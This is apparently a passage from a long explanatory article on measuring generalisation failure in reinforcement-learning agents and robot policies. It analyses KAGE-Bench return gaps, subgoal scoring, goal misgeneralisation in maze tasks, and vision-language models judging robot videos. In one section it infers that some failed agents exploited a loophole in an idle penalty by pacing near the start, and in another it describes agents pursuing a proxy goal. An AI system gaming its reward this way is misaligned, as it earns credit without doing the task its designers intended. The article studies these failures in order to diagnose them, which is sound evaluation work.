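| Low | High | High | Most episodes are near misses | Distances near the threshold, and time lost |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | Some episodes or training runs succeed and others fail early | The distribution of distances, by episode and by run |
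| Low | Medium | Medium or low | Most episodes stop partway | Where they stop |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent fails outright | Whether it ever learnt the task in training |
| Low | Low | High | The reward pays for something other than the task | What the agent does to earn it |

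## What the KAGE-Bench experiments found

When Cherepanov and colleagues changed the ground in their platform game from cyan to red, their trained agents' success rate fell from 86% to 32% and their average return fell by 161 points. A new background picture lowered the average return slightly more, by 170 points, but success fell only from 94% to 85%. Anyone who compared the two changes by return gap alone would wrongly conclude that the new background hurt task success more.

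### Thirty-four visual changes

Each of the benchmark's 34 pairs has a training condition and an evaluation condition that differ in one aspect of the game's appearance. Five pairs change how the character looks, for instance from a teal circle to a pink line, and ten change the background. Six add distractors, which are moving shapes or figures that have no effect on play. Three add light sources (the "effects" group), and nine apply a filter to the whole image, such as extra brightness or random noise. The remaining pair changes the colour of the ground (the "layout" group).

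Cherepanov and colleagues used PPO to train a convolutional network, a standard design for processing images. For every pair, they ran training ten times with different random seeds, for 25 million steps each. After every 300 updates, they tested the current agent in both conditions, using 128 episodes. Each update uses 16,384 steps, so a run has only about five checkpoints. For each run and measure, they kept the highest value from any checkpoint, then averaged these values across the ten runs.

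### Results by group

The table gives the averages for each group. The falls in distance and success are percentages of the training value.

| Group | Pairs | Distance, training | Distance, evaluation | Fall in distance | Success, training | Success, evaluation | Fall in success | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character's appearance | 5 | 396.5 | 386.9 | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 116.1 |
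| Background | 10 | 463.4 | 322.7 | 30.5% | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 817.5 |
| Distractors | 6 | 413.5 | 397.0 | 4.0% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 129.0 |
| Effects | 3 | 426.3 | 337.7 | 20.8% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 500.8 |
| Filters | 9 | 431.2 | 380.6 | 11.7% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 447.6 |
| Layout | 1 | 452.3 | 434.1 | 4.0% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 160.9 |

The January 2026 version of the paper by Cherepanov and colleagues lists a return gap of 691.0 for the background group. This must be a mistake, because the group's average returns in the same table, −118.3 and −935.8, differ by 817.5.

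Background changes have by far the largest return gap but rank only fourth by loss of success. Filters have a return gap little more than half as large, yet they nearly eliminate success. The rankings differ partly because the background group's average evaluation success of 42% combines two very different sets of results. In five of the group's ten pairs, the agents trained only on a black background, and their evaluation success was between 1% and 7%. In the other five, they trained on several colours or on pictures, and their evaluation success was between 65% and 98%.

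A related experiment shows how averaging over backgrounds can produce what looks like a gradual decline. Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on a black background, then evaluated them on black alone, black and white, black, white and red, and so on up to five colours. Success fell with each addition, and in January they called this a "clear dose-response trend". In the later ICML version, they explain that each episode has one background colour and that the colours get equal shares of the episodes. An agent that always succeeds on black and always fails on every other colour would therefore score 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, even if all the new colours were equally difficult. The companion experiment, which adds up to eleven distractors that look like the character, doesn't have this problem because the distractors all appear in the same episode, so the images do get harder to read.

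### Similar return gaps, different losses

The first five pairs in the next table have return gaps within 16 points of each other, but their drops in success range from 8% to 63%.

| What changes | Return gap | Fall in distance | Success, training | Success, evaluation | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background picture, with a skeleton as the character | 167.9 | 1.3% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 8.3% |
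| Background picture | 170.1 | 1.4% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
| Extra skeletons that follow the camera | 176.7 | 5.0% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 31.4% |
| Coarser pixels | 166.8 | 6.6% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 34.3% |
| Colour of the ground | 160.9 | 4.0% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Gaussian noise over the image | 210.3 | 6.4% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 85.6% |

The penalties explain much of the mismatch. For a character that only moves right or stands idle, each unit of lost distance lowers the return by 5.2 points, and each step of pressing jump lowers it by 10. With the new background picture, the agents covered about 7 units less, which accounts for 37 of the 170 points lost. The other 133 would correspond to about 13 extra steps of pressing jump, which reduce the return but do not stop the character from finishing. With the red ground, the agents covered 18 units less, which accounts for about 95 of the 161 points lost.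 That loss of return is small, but a character has only about ten steps to spare if it is to finish. These estimates are rough, since the published values may come from different checkpoints, but they suggest that the new picture mostly caused needless jumps, while the red ground mostly slowed the character. Discounting does not contribute to the mismatch, because the published returns are undiscounted.

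A gap of 210 points is small compared with the range of possible returns. In the best training result, the agents always succeeded and averaged −9.3, while random play averages −3,892. The gap is about 5% of the range between these two averages, even though Gaussian noise cut success from 90% to 13%. Random play is a rather extreme comparison in this game because it involves so much jumping. A character that stands still for the whole episode would return −2,550, and measured against that, the gap is still only about 8% of the range.

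The return gap for Gaussian noise is also hard to distinguish from chance variation between runs. The average returns were −158.6 in training (standard error 149.3) and −368.9 in evaluation (standard error 139.0). If the two sets of scores were independent, the difference in return would be about one standard error, and the fall in success would be more than seven. The scores are not independent, because the same runs produced both, so a run-by-run comparison would estimate the return gap more precisely. Someone with only the published averages could reasonably conclude that return had barely changed.

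Large return gaps reliably indicated a large loss of success in this benchmark. Seventeen pairs had a gap above 200, and every one of them lost at least 71% of its success. Seven had a gap below 60 and lost at most 19%. Mid-sized gaps were less informative, since the ten pairs with gaps between 84 and 190 lost anywhere from 8% to 63%. In their summary for general readers, Cherepanov and colleagues warn that an agent can look fine "by one common measure" and never finish the level. That warning is fair for a gap of 161 or 210 but less convincing for a gap of 1,500. Even the cut-offs of 60 and 200 can be identified only from the success rates, and different penalties would change them.

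### Running late and getting stuck

Removing all colour from the image gave one of the clearest results, because all ten runs had succeeded in the training condition. Average distance fell from 498.9 to 435.8 units, success from 100% to 2%, and return from −9.3 to −602.6. Cherepanov and colleagues interpret results like this as a failure of "task completion rather than basic locomotion".

An agent completes a level of the platform game by moving right at nearly full speed for 500 steps. There is no separate final act, such as opening a door, that it could get wrong. An agent that averages 436 units has fallen about 64 steps behind full speed, but a much smaller delay can reduce success. When an indigo circle drifted across the screen as a distractor, average distance fell from 498.5 to 479.2 units, or about 19 steps' worth, and success fell from 99% to 57%. With a lower success threshold,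 such as 400 units, both changes might look like mild slowdowns, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

The agents trained on a black background failed in a different way. When the background changed to random noise, success fell from 90% to 1%, about as low as without colour, but average distance fell to only 124 units. A character that covers 124 units, never jumps and otherwise stands idle would get a return of about −1,906. The agents averaged −1,979, so standing idle can account for nearly all of the lost return. The most likely explanation is that the character was pressed against a rise in the ground that the network no longer recognised as something to jump over.

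Removing colour and adding background noise leave success almost equally low, but the return gap is 593 for removing colour and 1,868 for background noise. Several backgrounds left the character stuck for hundreds of steps, losing 5.2 points a step, while filters more often delayed it. This helps to explain why backgrounds as a group have the largest return gap, even though filters reduce success more.

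### Runs that failed in both conditions

Cherepanov and colleagues say that some of their small return gaps arise because the agent fails in both training and evaluation. But average training success is at least 60% in all 34 pairs, so any evidence for the claim must come from individual runs. The paper doesn't list these, but readers can infer a good deal about them from its standard errors.

In one pair, the evaluation condition adds figures drawn from 27 character designs. The return gap is 0.6, the smallest in the benchmark, and the success rate is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13 in both conditions. A run's success rate must lie between 0 and 1. For ten such numbers with a mean of 0.80, the largest possible standard error is

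√(0.80 × 0.20 / 9) ≈ 0.133

and it occurs only when eight of the numbers are 1 and two are 0. The published value is almost at this maximum. If every run had succeeded in about 80% of its episodes, the standard error would have been closer to 0.01.

The other measures fit the same split. If eight runs covered 499 units each, like the successful runs elsewhere, and two covered 39, the mean would be 407.0 and the standard error 61.3. The published figures are 407.0 and 61.4. If the successful runs returned about −10, the two failed ones must have returned about −1,056 on average. The split is inferred from summary statistics, but such a close match would be a strange coincidence if the inference were wrong. The evaluation figures are nearly identical, so the same two runs almost certainly failed in evaluation too.

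In each of those two runs, the return gap was probably close to zero because the agent could not do the task in either condition. The eight successful runs must also have had gaps near zero, so the pair's average gap has a different explanation. Shared failure therefore seems to explain small gaps in single runs, but it doesn't explain any of the 34 published gaps. It matters most to researchers who train only once. With this training condition, they would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting an agent that never finishes a level but appears to generalise perfectly.

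The benchmark's example of a negligible gap has the same problem. On their project page, Cherepanov and colleagues use three distractor pairs as examples of negligible, moderate and severe gaps. In the negligible one, which adds skeleton figures to the level, success is 0.70 in training and 0.69 in evaluation, both with a standard error of 0.15. These figures match seven runs that always succeed and three that never do. The distances suggest that the three failed runs ended about 11 units from the start.

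Comparing returns with random play exposed weak agents in Procgen, but it would not catch these runs. The failed runs in the pair with 27 character designs scored about 2,800 points above the random agent and about 1,500 above a character that stands still. With a return of −1,056, the character can have been idle on at most about 200 of the 500 steps, so it must have moved on at least about 300. Yet at every checkpoint, its average distance from the starting point was no more than about 39 units. The simplest explanation is that these agents exploited the loophole in the idle penalty by pacing left and right near the start and rarely jumping.

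Failed runs were fairly common. In 19 of the 34 pairs, the training success rate and its standard error match an all-or-nothing split with between one and four failures out of ten, for a total of 39 failed runs out of 190. As a result, chance alone had a large effect on the averages. All nine filter pairs list the same training condition, "no filters", but their training success ranges from 60% to 100% and their training return from −581 to −9. This spread of 571 points is larger than 26 of the benchmark's 34 return gaps. Subtracting one condition's return from the other's removes much of this noise, because a run that fails equally in both conditions adds nothing to the gap, but it also hides the failure for the same reason.

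Failed runs can also make a measure improve when performance gets worse. Colour jitter, a filter that shifts the image's colours at random on every step, lowered success from 0.80 to 0.07 and return from −217 to −500, but average distance rose from 407 to 421 units. The training figures again match two failed runs out of ten, stuck at about 40 units. Under colour jitter the standard error of the distance fell from 61.5 to 29.0, so the runs must have become more alike. If they are split into the same groups of eight and two, the new figures would fit successful runs that dropped from 499 to about 465 units and failed runs that rose from 40 to about 247. A flickering image might well free an agent that repeats the same useless movements, because it keeps changing the network's input. If so, the average rose because the filter helped the two failed agents gain more distance in total than the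 eight successful ones lost.

### The best checkpoint for each measure

Each published value is the average, across runs, of the highest score each run reached at any checkpoint. Cherepanov and colleagues take the maximum separately for each measure and condition, so the values in a single row can come from different checkpoints. The table shows an invented run with two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Training success | Evaluation success | Gap |
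|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Late | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Reported | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Neither version of this agent has a gap of 0.40, and neither combines perfect training success with 60% success in evaluation.

Taking a maximum also inflates scores that vary by chance. Suppose an agent's true evaluation success is 50% at all five checkpoints. A test of 128 episodes has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, and the highest of five such results will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average. The reported figure would therefore be around 55%. Averaging over ten seeds does not remove this bias, because every seed's maximum has it. If training success is 100%, it cannot be inflated, so a true gap of 50 points would appear as about 45.

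Cherepanov and colleagues defend reporting the maximum as a measure of the most transfer a method can achieve. Performance in new conditions often peaks at a different time in each run, so any fixed checkpoint would be arbitrary. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) give some support to this concern in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds each, and compared ways of choosing which version of the agent to report. Choosing by separate validation episodes gave a better policy than keeping the last one in about two thirds of comparisons. When performance had fallen far below its earlier peak, choosing by validation gave the better policy in every comparison that was not a tie.

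KAGE-Bench uses the same episodes to choose a policy and to score it, which biases the score upward. Echevarrieta and colleagues removed this bias by choosing a policy with one set of starting states and scoring it on a different set of 500. KAGE-Bench also uses results from the evaluation condition to pick the best evaluation score, which someone deploying an agent in an unfamiliar setting cannot do. A stricter protocol would choose one checkpoint using fresh episodes from the training condition and report every measure for that checkpoint in both conditions.

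The bias makes the worst results more convincing. Average success under the filters was only 11% even when counting each run's best checkpoint, and an ordinary checkpoint would presumably do worse. Small gaps need more caution, because two conditions can have equal maxima even if the agent was never good at both at the same checkpoint.

### Training with coloured patches

All the results so far come from one simple platform game with stylised changes to its appearance. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs by testing many visual settings on the same kind of PPO agent that they then used for the main results. They kept a mixture of mild and severe changes, so the benchmark's averages partly reflect which changes they selected. They acknowledge that the groups might rank differently with another agent.

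Cherepanov and colleagues tested one alternative, RAD-PPO, on eight of the hardest pairs. RAD-PPO alters the images during training so that the agent learns not to depend on incidental details. The version that worked, cutout-colour, covers a random rectangle of the image with a random colour. Agents trained this way succeeded in every training run, and they report an improvement over ordinary PPO on seven of the eight pairs. The table compares six of these pairs.

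| What changes | Return gap, PPO | Return gap, RAD-PPO | Evaluation success, PPO | Evaluation success, RAD-PPO | Fall in success, PPO | Fall in success, RAD-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes that look like the character | 418.4 | 177.7 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| Four lights | 638.5 | 523.4 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Brightness | 506.9 | 312.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 95.6% | 84.0% |
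| Hue | 727.9 | 671.7 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Bright centre (radial light) | 490.6 | 565.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 98.3% | 89.0% |
| Colour of the ground | 160.9 | 593.7 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 62.8% | 96.0% |

For the radial light, the return gap and the success rate rank the two methods differently. RAD-PPO has a larger return gap than ordinary PPO, so by that measure it generalises worse, but its evaluation success is higher (11% compared with 1%) and its evaluation return is better by almost 500 points. Its gap is larger because its training return is better by even more, at −12 compared with −581. Ordinary PPO's training figures for this pair match four failed runs out of ten, and runs that fail in training cannot show a drop in success at evaluation.

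The return gap can also shrink a lot while the agent still fails most of the time. With seven lookalike shapes, RAD-PPO cut the gap by 58%, but the agents still missed the finish in about two thirds of episodes. On the two background pairs, the gap fell by more than four fifths, from 1,868 to 292 for the noise background and from 1,464 to 248 for the purple one. Both remaining gaps are larger than the gap of 210 that accompanied an 86% loss of success under Gaussian noise, so they are not evidence that the problem is solved.

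Changing the colour of the ground reversed the ranking of the two methods. It was the mildest of the eight changes for ordinary PPO but one of the most severe for RAD-PPO, whose success rate fell from 100% to 4%. Cherepanov and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but an agent that learns to ignore patches of unfamiliar colour may come to rely on the ground being cyan and treat red ground as another patch. The result supports their warning that the ranking of visual changes depends on the agent.

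Four other methods never learnt the game, with training success of about 1%. One was a version of RAD-PPO that crops and resizes the images, and the other three, CURL, DrQ and SVEA, reuse stored experience. Cherepanov and colleagues blame augmentations that move things around on the screen, since an agent needs to know exactly where the character and the next obstacle are to time a jump. The contrast between the two versions of RAD-PPO supports this explanation, but it is less certain for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which also differ from PPO in how they learn. The paper gives no return gaps for these four methods, although they would have been its best test of the claim about shared failure.

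## How failed episodes are diagnosed in more complex tasks

To put a cup in a drawer and close it, a robot must open the drawer, pick up the cup, put it inside and push the drawer shut. No single distance measures its progress through these steps, so researchers count how many it completes. This distinguishes a robot that gets stuck at the first step from one that misses only the last. The count can still be misleading if the robot completes every step with the wrong cup. Outside a simulator, a person or an automated system also has to review the video to determine what happened.

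### Counting subgoals

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that direct one to three simulated robots through jobs such as sorting laundry, making coffee and delivering goods. The models choose from ready-made skills, such as "take" or "press", and the simulator handles the movements. A job needs 10 to 90 successful skill uses, and the user may interrupt it or change the instructions partway through.

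An episode succeeds only if the robots complete the whole job. *Goal completion* gives partial credit:

GC = (1/N) Σ c_i / g_i

N is the number of episodes, g_i is the number of subgoals that episode i requires, and c_i is the number completed by the end. Every subgoal in an episode counts equally, and so does every episode.

Suppose a robot is taking six parcels to an office. After it delivers four, the user asks it to fetch some medicine before continuing. The benchmark would split the job into three subgoals: the first four parcels (X₁), the medicine (Y) and the last two parcels (X₂). If the robot fetches the medicine and then announces that it has finished, its goal completion is 2/3, but it has failed the episode. If a second episode succeeds and a third runs out of time after three parcels, goal completion averages (0.67 + 1 + 0)/3, or 56%, and the success rate is 33%. The three parcels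 in the last episode don't count toward goal completion because the robot had not finished X₁.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Bernat and colleagues trained on about 260,000 example decisions. The last column shows the average completion in failed episodes, calculated as (GC − success rate)/(1 − success rate) because a successful episode completes every subgoal.

| Skill uses needed | Success rate | Goal completion | Completion in failed episodes |
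|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 72.7% | 80.4% | 28% |
| 16–30 | 39.3% | 66.6% | 45% |
| 31–45 | 32.4% | 52.7% | 30% |
| 46–65 | 30.0% | 53.4% | 33% |
| 66–90 | 21.9% | 37.2% | 20% |

Between the shortest jobs and the next group, the success rate fell by 33 points, while goal completion fell by only 14. The model failed more often on the longer jobs, but it got nearly halfway through the ones it failed. In failed episodes on the longest jobs, it completed only a fifth of the subgoals. If subgoals are of similar size, that is still 13 to 18 uses of a skill, more than most of the shortest jobs need in total.

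Goal completion also distinguishes between models that almost never succeed. Before training, Qwen3-4B succeeded at none of the jobs in the two longest groups, but it completed 3.4% of the subgoals in one and 2.0% in the other. On the shortest jobs, it completed 10.6% of the subgoals and succeeded 2.4% of the time.

Neither measure shows which subgoal is missing. To find out, Bernat and colleagues checked the records of individual episodes with several robots. The trained Qwen3-4B failed in all 12 of its chances to resume an interrupted job, while GPT-6.1-Sol, a much stronger model, succeeded in 12 of 21. Qwen3-4B also wrongly reassigned or cancelled a robot in 22 of 27 decisions about interruptions. Even on jobs without any disturbances, its success rate was 68% with one robot but 11% with several, while GPT-6.1-Sol's was about 74% in both cases.

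The same benchmark has an alternative to subtracting one condition's score from another's. *Conditional robustness* is the share of jobs a model completes without disturbances that it still completes when, for example, a grasp fails or the user interrupts. A model gets no credit for consistency when it fails in both conditions, and the measure is undefined if it completes no jobs without disturbances. However, a weak model is tested only on the few jobs it can do. Under interruptions, the trained Qwen3-4B kept a larger share of its successes than GPT-6.1-Sol did, although it completed fewer jobs overall.

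### A score that reaches 100 only on success

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for Mind2Act World, which has 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten mainly test memory, ten test precise or well-timed movement, and ten combine the two. Huang and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models that called motion tools and six robot policies trained on demonstrations, for a total of 56,700 episodes.

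Each episode gets a task score from 0 to 100, and only successful episodes score 100. The rule for partial credit differs by task. In one task, the robot assembles meals from items on a conveyor belt. It earns credit for each requested item that it releases into the correct tray, if the item stays there. To score 100, it must also complete every order and retrieve the trays.

The table shows the average task score and success rate for three of the systems.

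| System | Memory: score / success | Movement: score / success | Combined: score / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (language model) | 53.9 / 52.7% | 40.4 / 39.0% | 13.3 / 12.0% |
| π0.5 (trained policy) | 4.5 / 3.5% | 15.9 / 12.0% | 5.1 / 3.6% |
| X-VLA (trained policy) | 1.4 / 1.0% | 21.9 / 19.6% | 0.7 / 0.2% |

Judging by its success rates, GPT-6 Astra seems to have trouble combining abilities it already has. If a combined task needed one independent success of each kind, the model's expected success rate would be 0.527 × 0.390, or about 21%, but its actual rate was 12%. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues call the combination of reasoning and execution "the main open problem".

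The partial scores suggest a simpler explanation, that most episodes on the combined tasks failed near the start, before the robot had much to combine. A robot that could do the separate steps but not link them should get some way into a task before failing. But GPT-6 Astra's failed episodes on these tasks averaged only about 1.5 points out of 100, and no system's average score on them was more than 1.5 points above its success rate. Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from these scores.

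A low partial score proves an early failure only if the scoring rule rewards early steps. Episode records help show where a policy failed. In a bridge-building task, a policy called G0.5 grasped no pieces in 202 of 300 episodes. In a task about restoring a drawing on a whiteboard, 299 of its 300 episodes ended before it had lifted the board off its stand. A policy called InternW0 failed differently in a cooking task. In 271 of 300 episodes, it switched on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot, which is a failure to check one step before starting the next.

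Huang and colleagues also classified every failed episode of three systems by the first error from which the system could not recover. Errors in physical execution accounted for 37% to 55% of each system's failures, and errors in linking actions to their outcomes for only 6% to 11%. Fixed rules classified 22% to 38% of the cases. A language model classified the rest, and people reviewed its uncertain classifications, so the exact percentages depend partly on the model's accuracy.

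### Credit that never leads to completion

Partial scores depend on how someone divides the task into subgoals. Suppose the drawer task has four equally weighted subgoals: open the drawer, pick up the cup, put it inside and close the drawer. One robot always opens the drawer and picks up the cup, then drops it. Another completes all four subgoals in 40% of episodes and none in the rest. The first robot has the higher goal completion, 50% against 40%, but it never puts the cup away.

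A third robot, which never moves, might score 25% because the drawer starts closed and has to be closed at the end. An evaluator can prevent this by giving credit for closing the drawer only if the cup is inside. Measuring the score of a robot that does nothing or acts at random would also help, just as a random policy's return helps to interpret an agent's return.

Easy subgoals can be less obvious than this. In the benchmark by Bernat and colleagues, when a job calls for a simple acknowledgement, any non-empty reply is enough. If such replies are treated as subgoals, each counts as much as a delivery.

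In one of Mind2Act World's movement tasks, the robot must press buttons when they light up. π0.5 averaged 14.8 points on it, presumably for getting some of the presses right, but did not complete any of its 300 episodes. That score may help someone trying to improve the policy, but it is no better than zero for someone who needs the task done. A score of 100 always means success, but a near miss can earn almost as much, as it can under a shaped reward.

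Partial credit can also change which system ranks higher. X-VLA completed 626 of its 9,000 episodes and π0.5 completed 574 of its 9,000, but π0.5 had the higher overall score, 7.6 to 6.2. This is partly because the overall score gives half its weight to the combined tasks, where π0.5 does better. With equal weights for the three groups, π0.5 would still score higher, 8.5 to 8.0, because of the credit it earned in failed episodes. Huang and colleagues justify the extra weight by arguing that a robot is useful when it completes whole workflows. That priority is sensible, but it also supports ranking systems by success and using partial scores to find out why they fail. Huang and colleagues also warn against comparing scores between tasks, because 20 points may represent very different amounts of work.

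They plan to add a more informative measure, the share of episodes reaching each stage that go on to pass it. For the robot that always drops the cup, this would be 100% for opening the drawer, 100% for picking up the cup and 0% for putting it inside. The measure needs no weights and immediately shows that the robot fails at the last stage.

### Capable agents that pursue the wrong goal

Counting steps assumes that the agent is attempting the right task. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them as if it were pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse in small mazes. In one game, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels,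 so a mouse that goes to that corner usually reaches the cheese.

The *true return* rewards reaching the cheese, while the *proxy return*, which the researchers use only to score trained agents, rewards reaching the corner. In a second game, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy return rewards reaching the dish. In a third, the mouse uses keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so collecting every key works well there but wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

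Let α be the share of training levels in which the cheese is not in the corner. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always goes to the corner has an average training return at most α below the best possible, because it acts optimally on all the other levels. With α = 1%, the gap is at most 0.01. Training that stops that close to the optimum could therefore produce an agent that ignores the cheese. When researchers test this agent on levels with the cheese placed at random, its true return may fall sharply.

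The return gap would be large in this case, correctly indicating that something was wrong. But it would be just as large if the agent could not find its way around the new mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two checks to rule this out. The true return was high on ordinary levels, where the two goals agree, and on levels where the goals differ, the proxy return was high where the true return was low. An agent that could not navigate would have scored poorly on both checks. Some of the random mazes have no route to the cheese, so they used agents trained only on levels where the goals differ to show how high a true return one could expect.

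This evidence is convincing for the cheese games, at least as a description of behaviour. The mouse can still navigate, although it may go to the corner because it never learnt to recognise cheese anywhere else. The evidence from the game with keys is weaker, because the researchers measured how many keys the mouse carried, and a mouse that was bad at finding chests would also carry many keys.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents misgeneralised in the corner and key games until α reached about 10%. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with methods based on *regret*, the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. These methods look for levels with high regret and train on them more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is not in the corner, so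 those levels come up more often. In the corner game, every version of this approach prevented misgeneralisation with α = 1%, and some did so with less.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that an ideal version would always work. If an agent's regret is at most ε on every level, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of those levels, including the ones used for evaluation. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level and that training can reach the levels where the goals differ.

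Regret also avoids the cancellation that affects the return gap, because an agent that fails in both conditions has high regret in both wherever a better agent could succeed. But calculating regret requires the best possible return, which can be hard to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it for their mazes, but they also tried a more widely applicable estimate, the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. If the agent has always failed on a level, this estimate makes its regret zero and hides the failure, as the return gap can. In the game with keys, where a high return is hard to get by luck, one method that used this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

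### Completing a different task from the one requested

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can go wrong in a similar way. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, tested robot policies in scenes with several objects and several places to put them, so that a policy could not guess the task from the image alone. The simulator lists the other tasks that would have been possible in each scene and records whether a failed episode completed one of them. If S is the success rate and D is the rate of completing one of these distractor tasks, then

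Language-following rate = S / (S + D)

This is the share of completed tasks that were the right one. From S and the language-following rate, we can estimate how often the robot completed a wrong task or none at all. The last two columns of the table show these estimates.

| System and test | Success | Language-following rate | Wrong task | No task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, one arm, familiar tasks | 62.8% | 87.6% | 9% | 28% |
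| π0.5, one arm, new combinations of steps | 46.7% | 81.5% | 11% | 43% |
| π0.5, one arm, new kinds of object | 26.4% | 44.1% | 33% | 40% |
| π0.5, two arms, new kinds of object | 18.6% | 28.7% | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms, new kinds of object | 52.4% | 79.5% | 14% | 34% |

New combinations of familiar steps and new kinds of object both lowered π0.5's success rate. Nearly all the additional failures with new combinations were episodes in which the policy completed nothing. When the objects were new, it completed a wrong task more often than the right one, which Wilcox and colleagues attribute to difficulty in matching words to unfamiliar objects. The scenes also contained objects from training, so the policy may have acted on those instead.

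In the last two rows, π0.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each completed some task in about 65% of episodes, but for GPT-6.1-Sol it was usually the requested one. The success rates alone don't show this similarity and might suggest that π0.5 was much worse at handling objects. GPT-6.1-Sol's figures are less precise because it had only 10 attempts per task, compared with 50 for π0.5.

The language-following rate has to be read alongside the success rate because it excludes episodes in which the robot completes no task. A robot that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and otherwise does nothing has a perfect language-following rate. The rate also excludes episodes in which the robot picks up the wrong cup and drops it, since the robot has not completed a distractor task. The simulator can detect only the wrong tasks on its list, just as a proxy return can reveal only a wrong goal that the researchers have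 thought of.

### When a model judges the video

In a simulator, a program can check whether the cup is in the drawer. With a real robot, researchers increasingly show a video to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and ask it whether the attempt succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts, including 1,176 failures. The attempts came from 14 public collections, 12 of them recorded with real robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged.

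*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of real successes that a judge accepts and the share of real failures that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, and GPT-4o averaged 0.69. Five models that other researchers had built specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63. The panel did not include GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, which may do better.

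The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two things had made contact. None scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that has gone in, so these judges are least reliable on near misses. They also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, and their reasoning tended to be longer when they were wrong. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome improved the best judge by about two points.

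A tendency to answer "success" matters most when an agent usually fails. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts and f its false-positive rate, the share of real failures that it accepts. The success rate that the judge reports is

p·t + (1 − p)·f

If the true rate falls from p in training to q in evaluation, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the reported gap is

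(p − q)(t − f)

A judge with true positive rate t and false positive rate f has a balanced accuracy of (t + 1 − f)/2, so t − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 therefore shrinks every gap in success rate to 54% of its true size, whatever its mix of errors. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 shrinks the gap to 20%.

The table uses invented rates of t = 84% and f = 30%, which give a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and a bias towards success. The success rates are also invented.

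| True success, training | True success, evaluation | True gap | Reported success, training | Reported success, evaluation | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 40 points | 78.6% | 57.0% | 21.6 points |
| 10% | 2% | 8 points | 35.4% | 31.1% | 4.3 points |
| 0% | 0% | 0 points | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 points |

In the middle row, the agent loses four fifths of its successes, but the loss measured with the judge is about an eighth. In the last row, an agent that never succeeds appears to complete 30% of its episodes in both conditions. Measuring success rate instead of return would normally reveal this agent's failure, but with such a judge the agent looks mediocre and appears to generalise perfectly.

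Researchers who know t and f can correct the reported rate by subtracting f and dividing by t − f. For the reported 35.4%, this gives (0.354 − 0.30)/0.54, or 10%. Dividing by 0.54 nearly doubles any sampling error in the reported rate, so they need more episodes to reach the same precision.

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are known for each condition. A change in lighting or background may cause the judge, as well as the robot, to make more errors. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time in both conditions, but the judge's false-positive rate rises from 30% to 50% under the new lighting. The reported success rate then rises from 57% to 67%, although the robot performs no better. To detect this, people would have to label a sample of episodes from both conditions by hand and estimate t and f separately for each condition.
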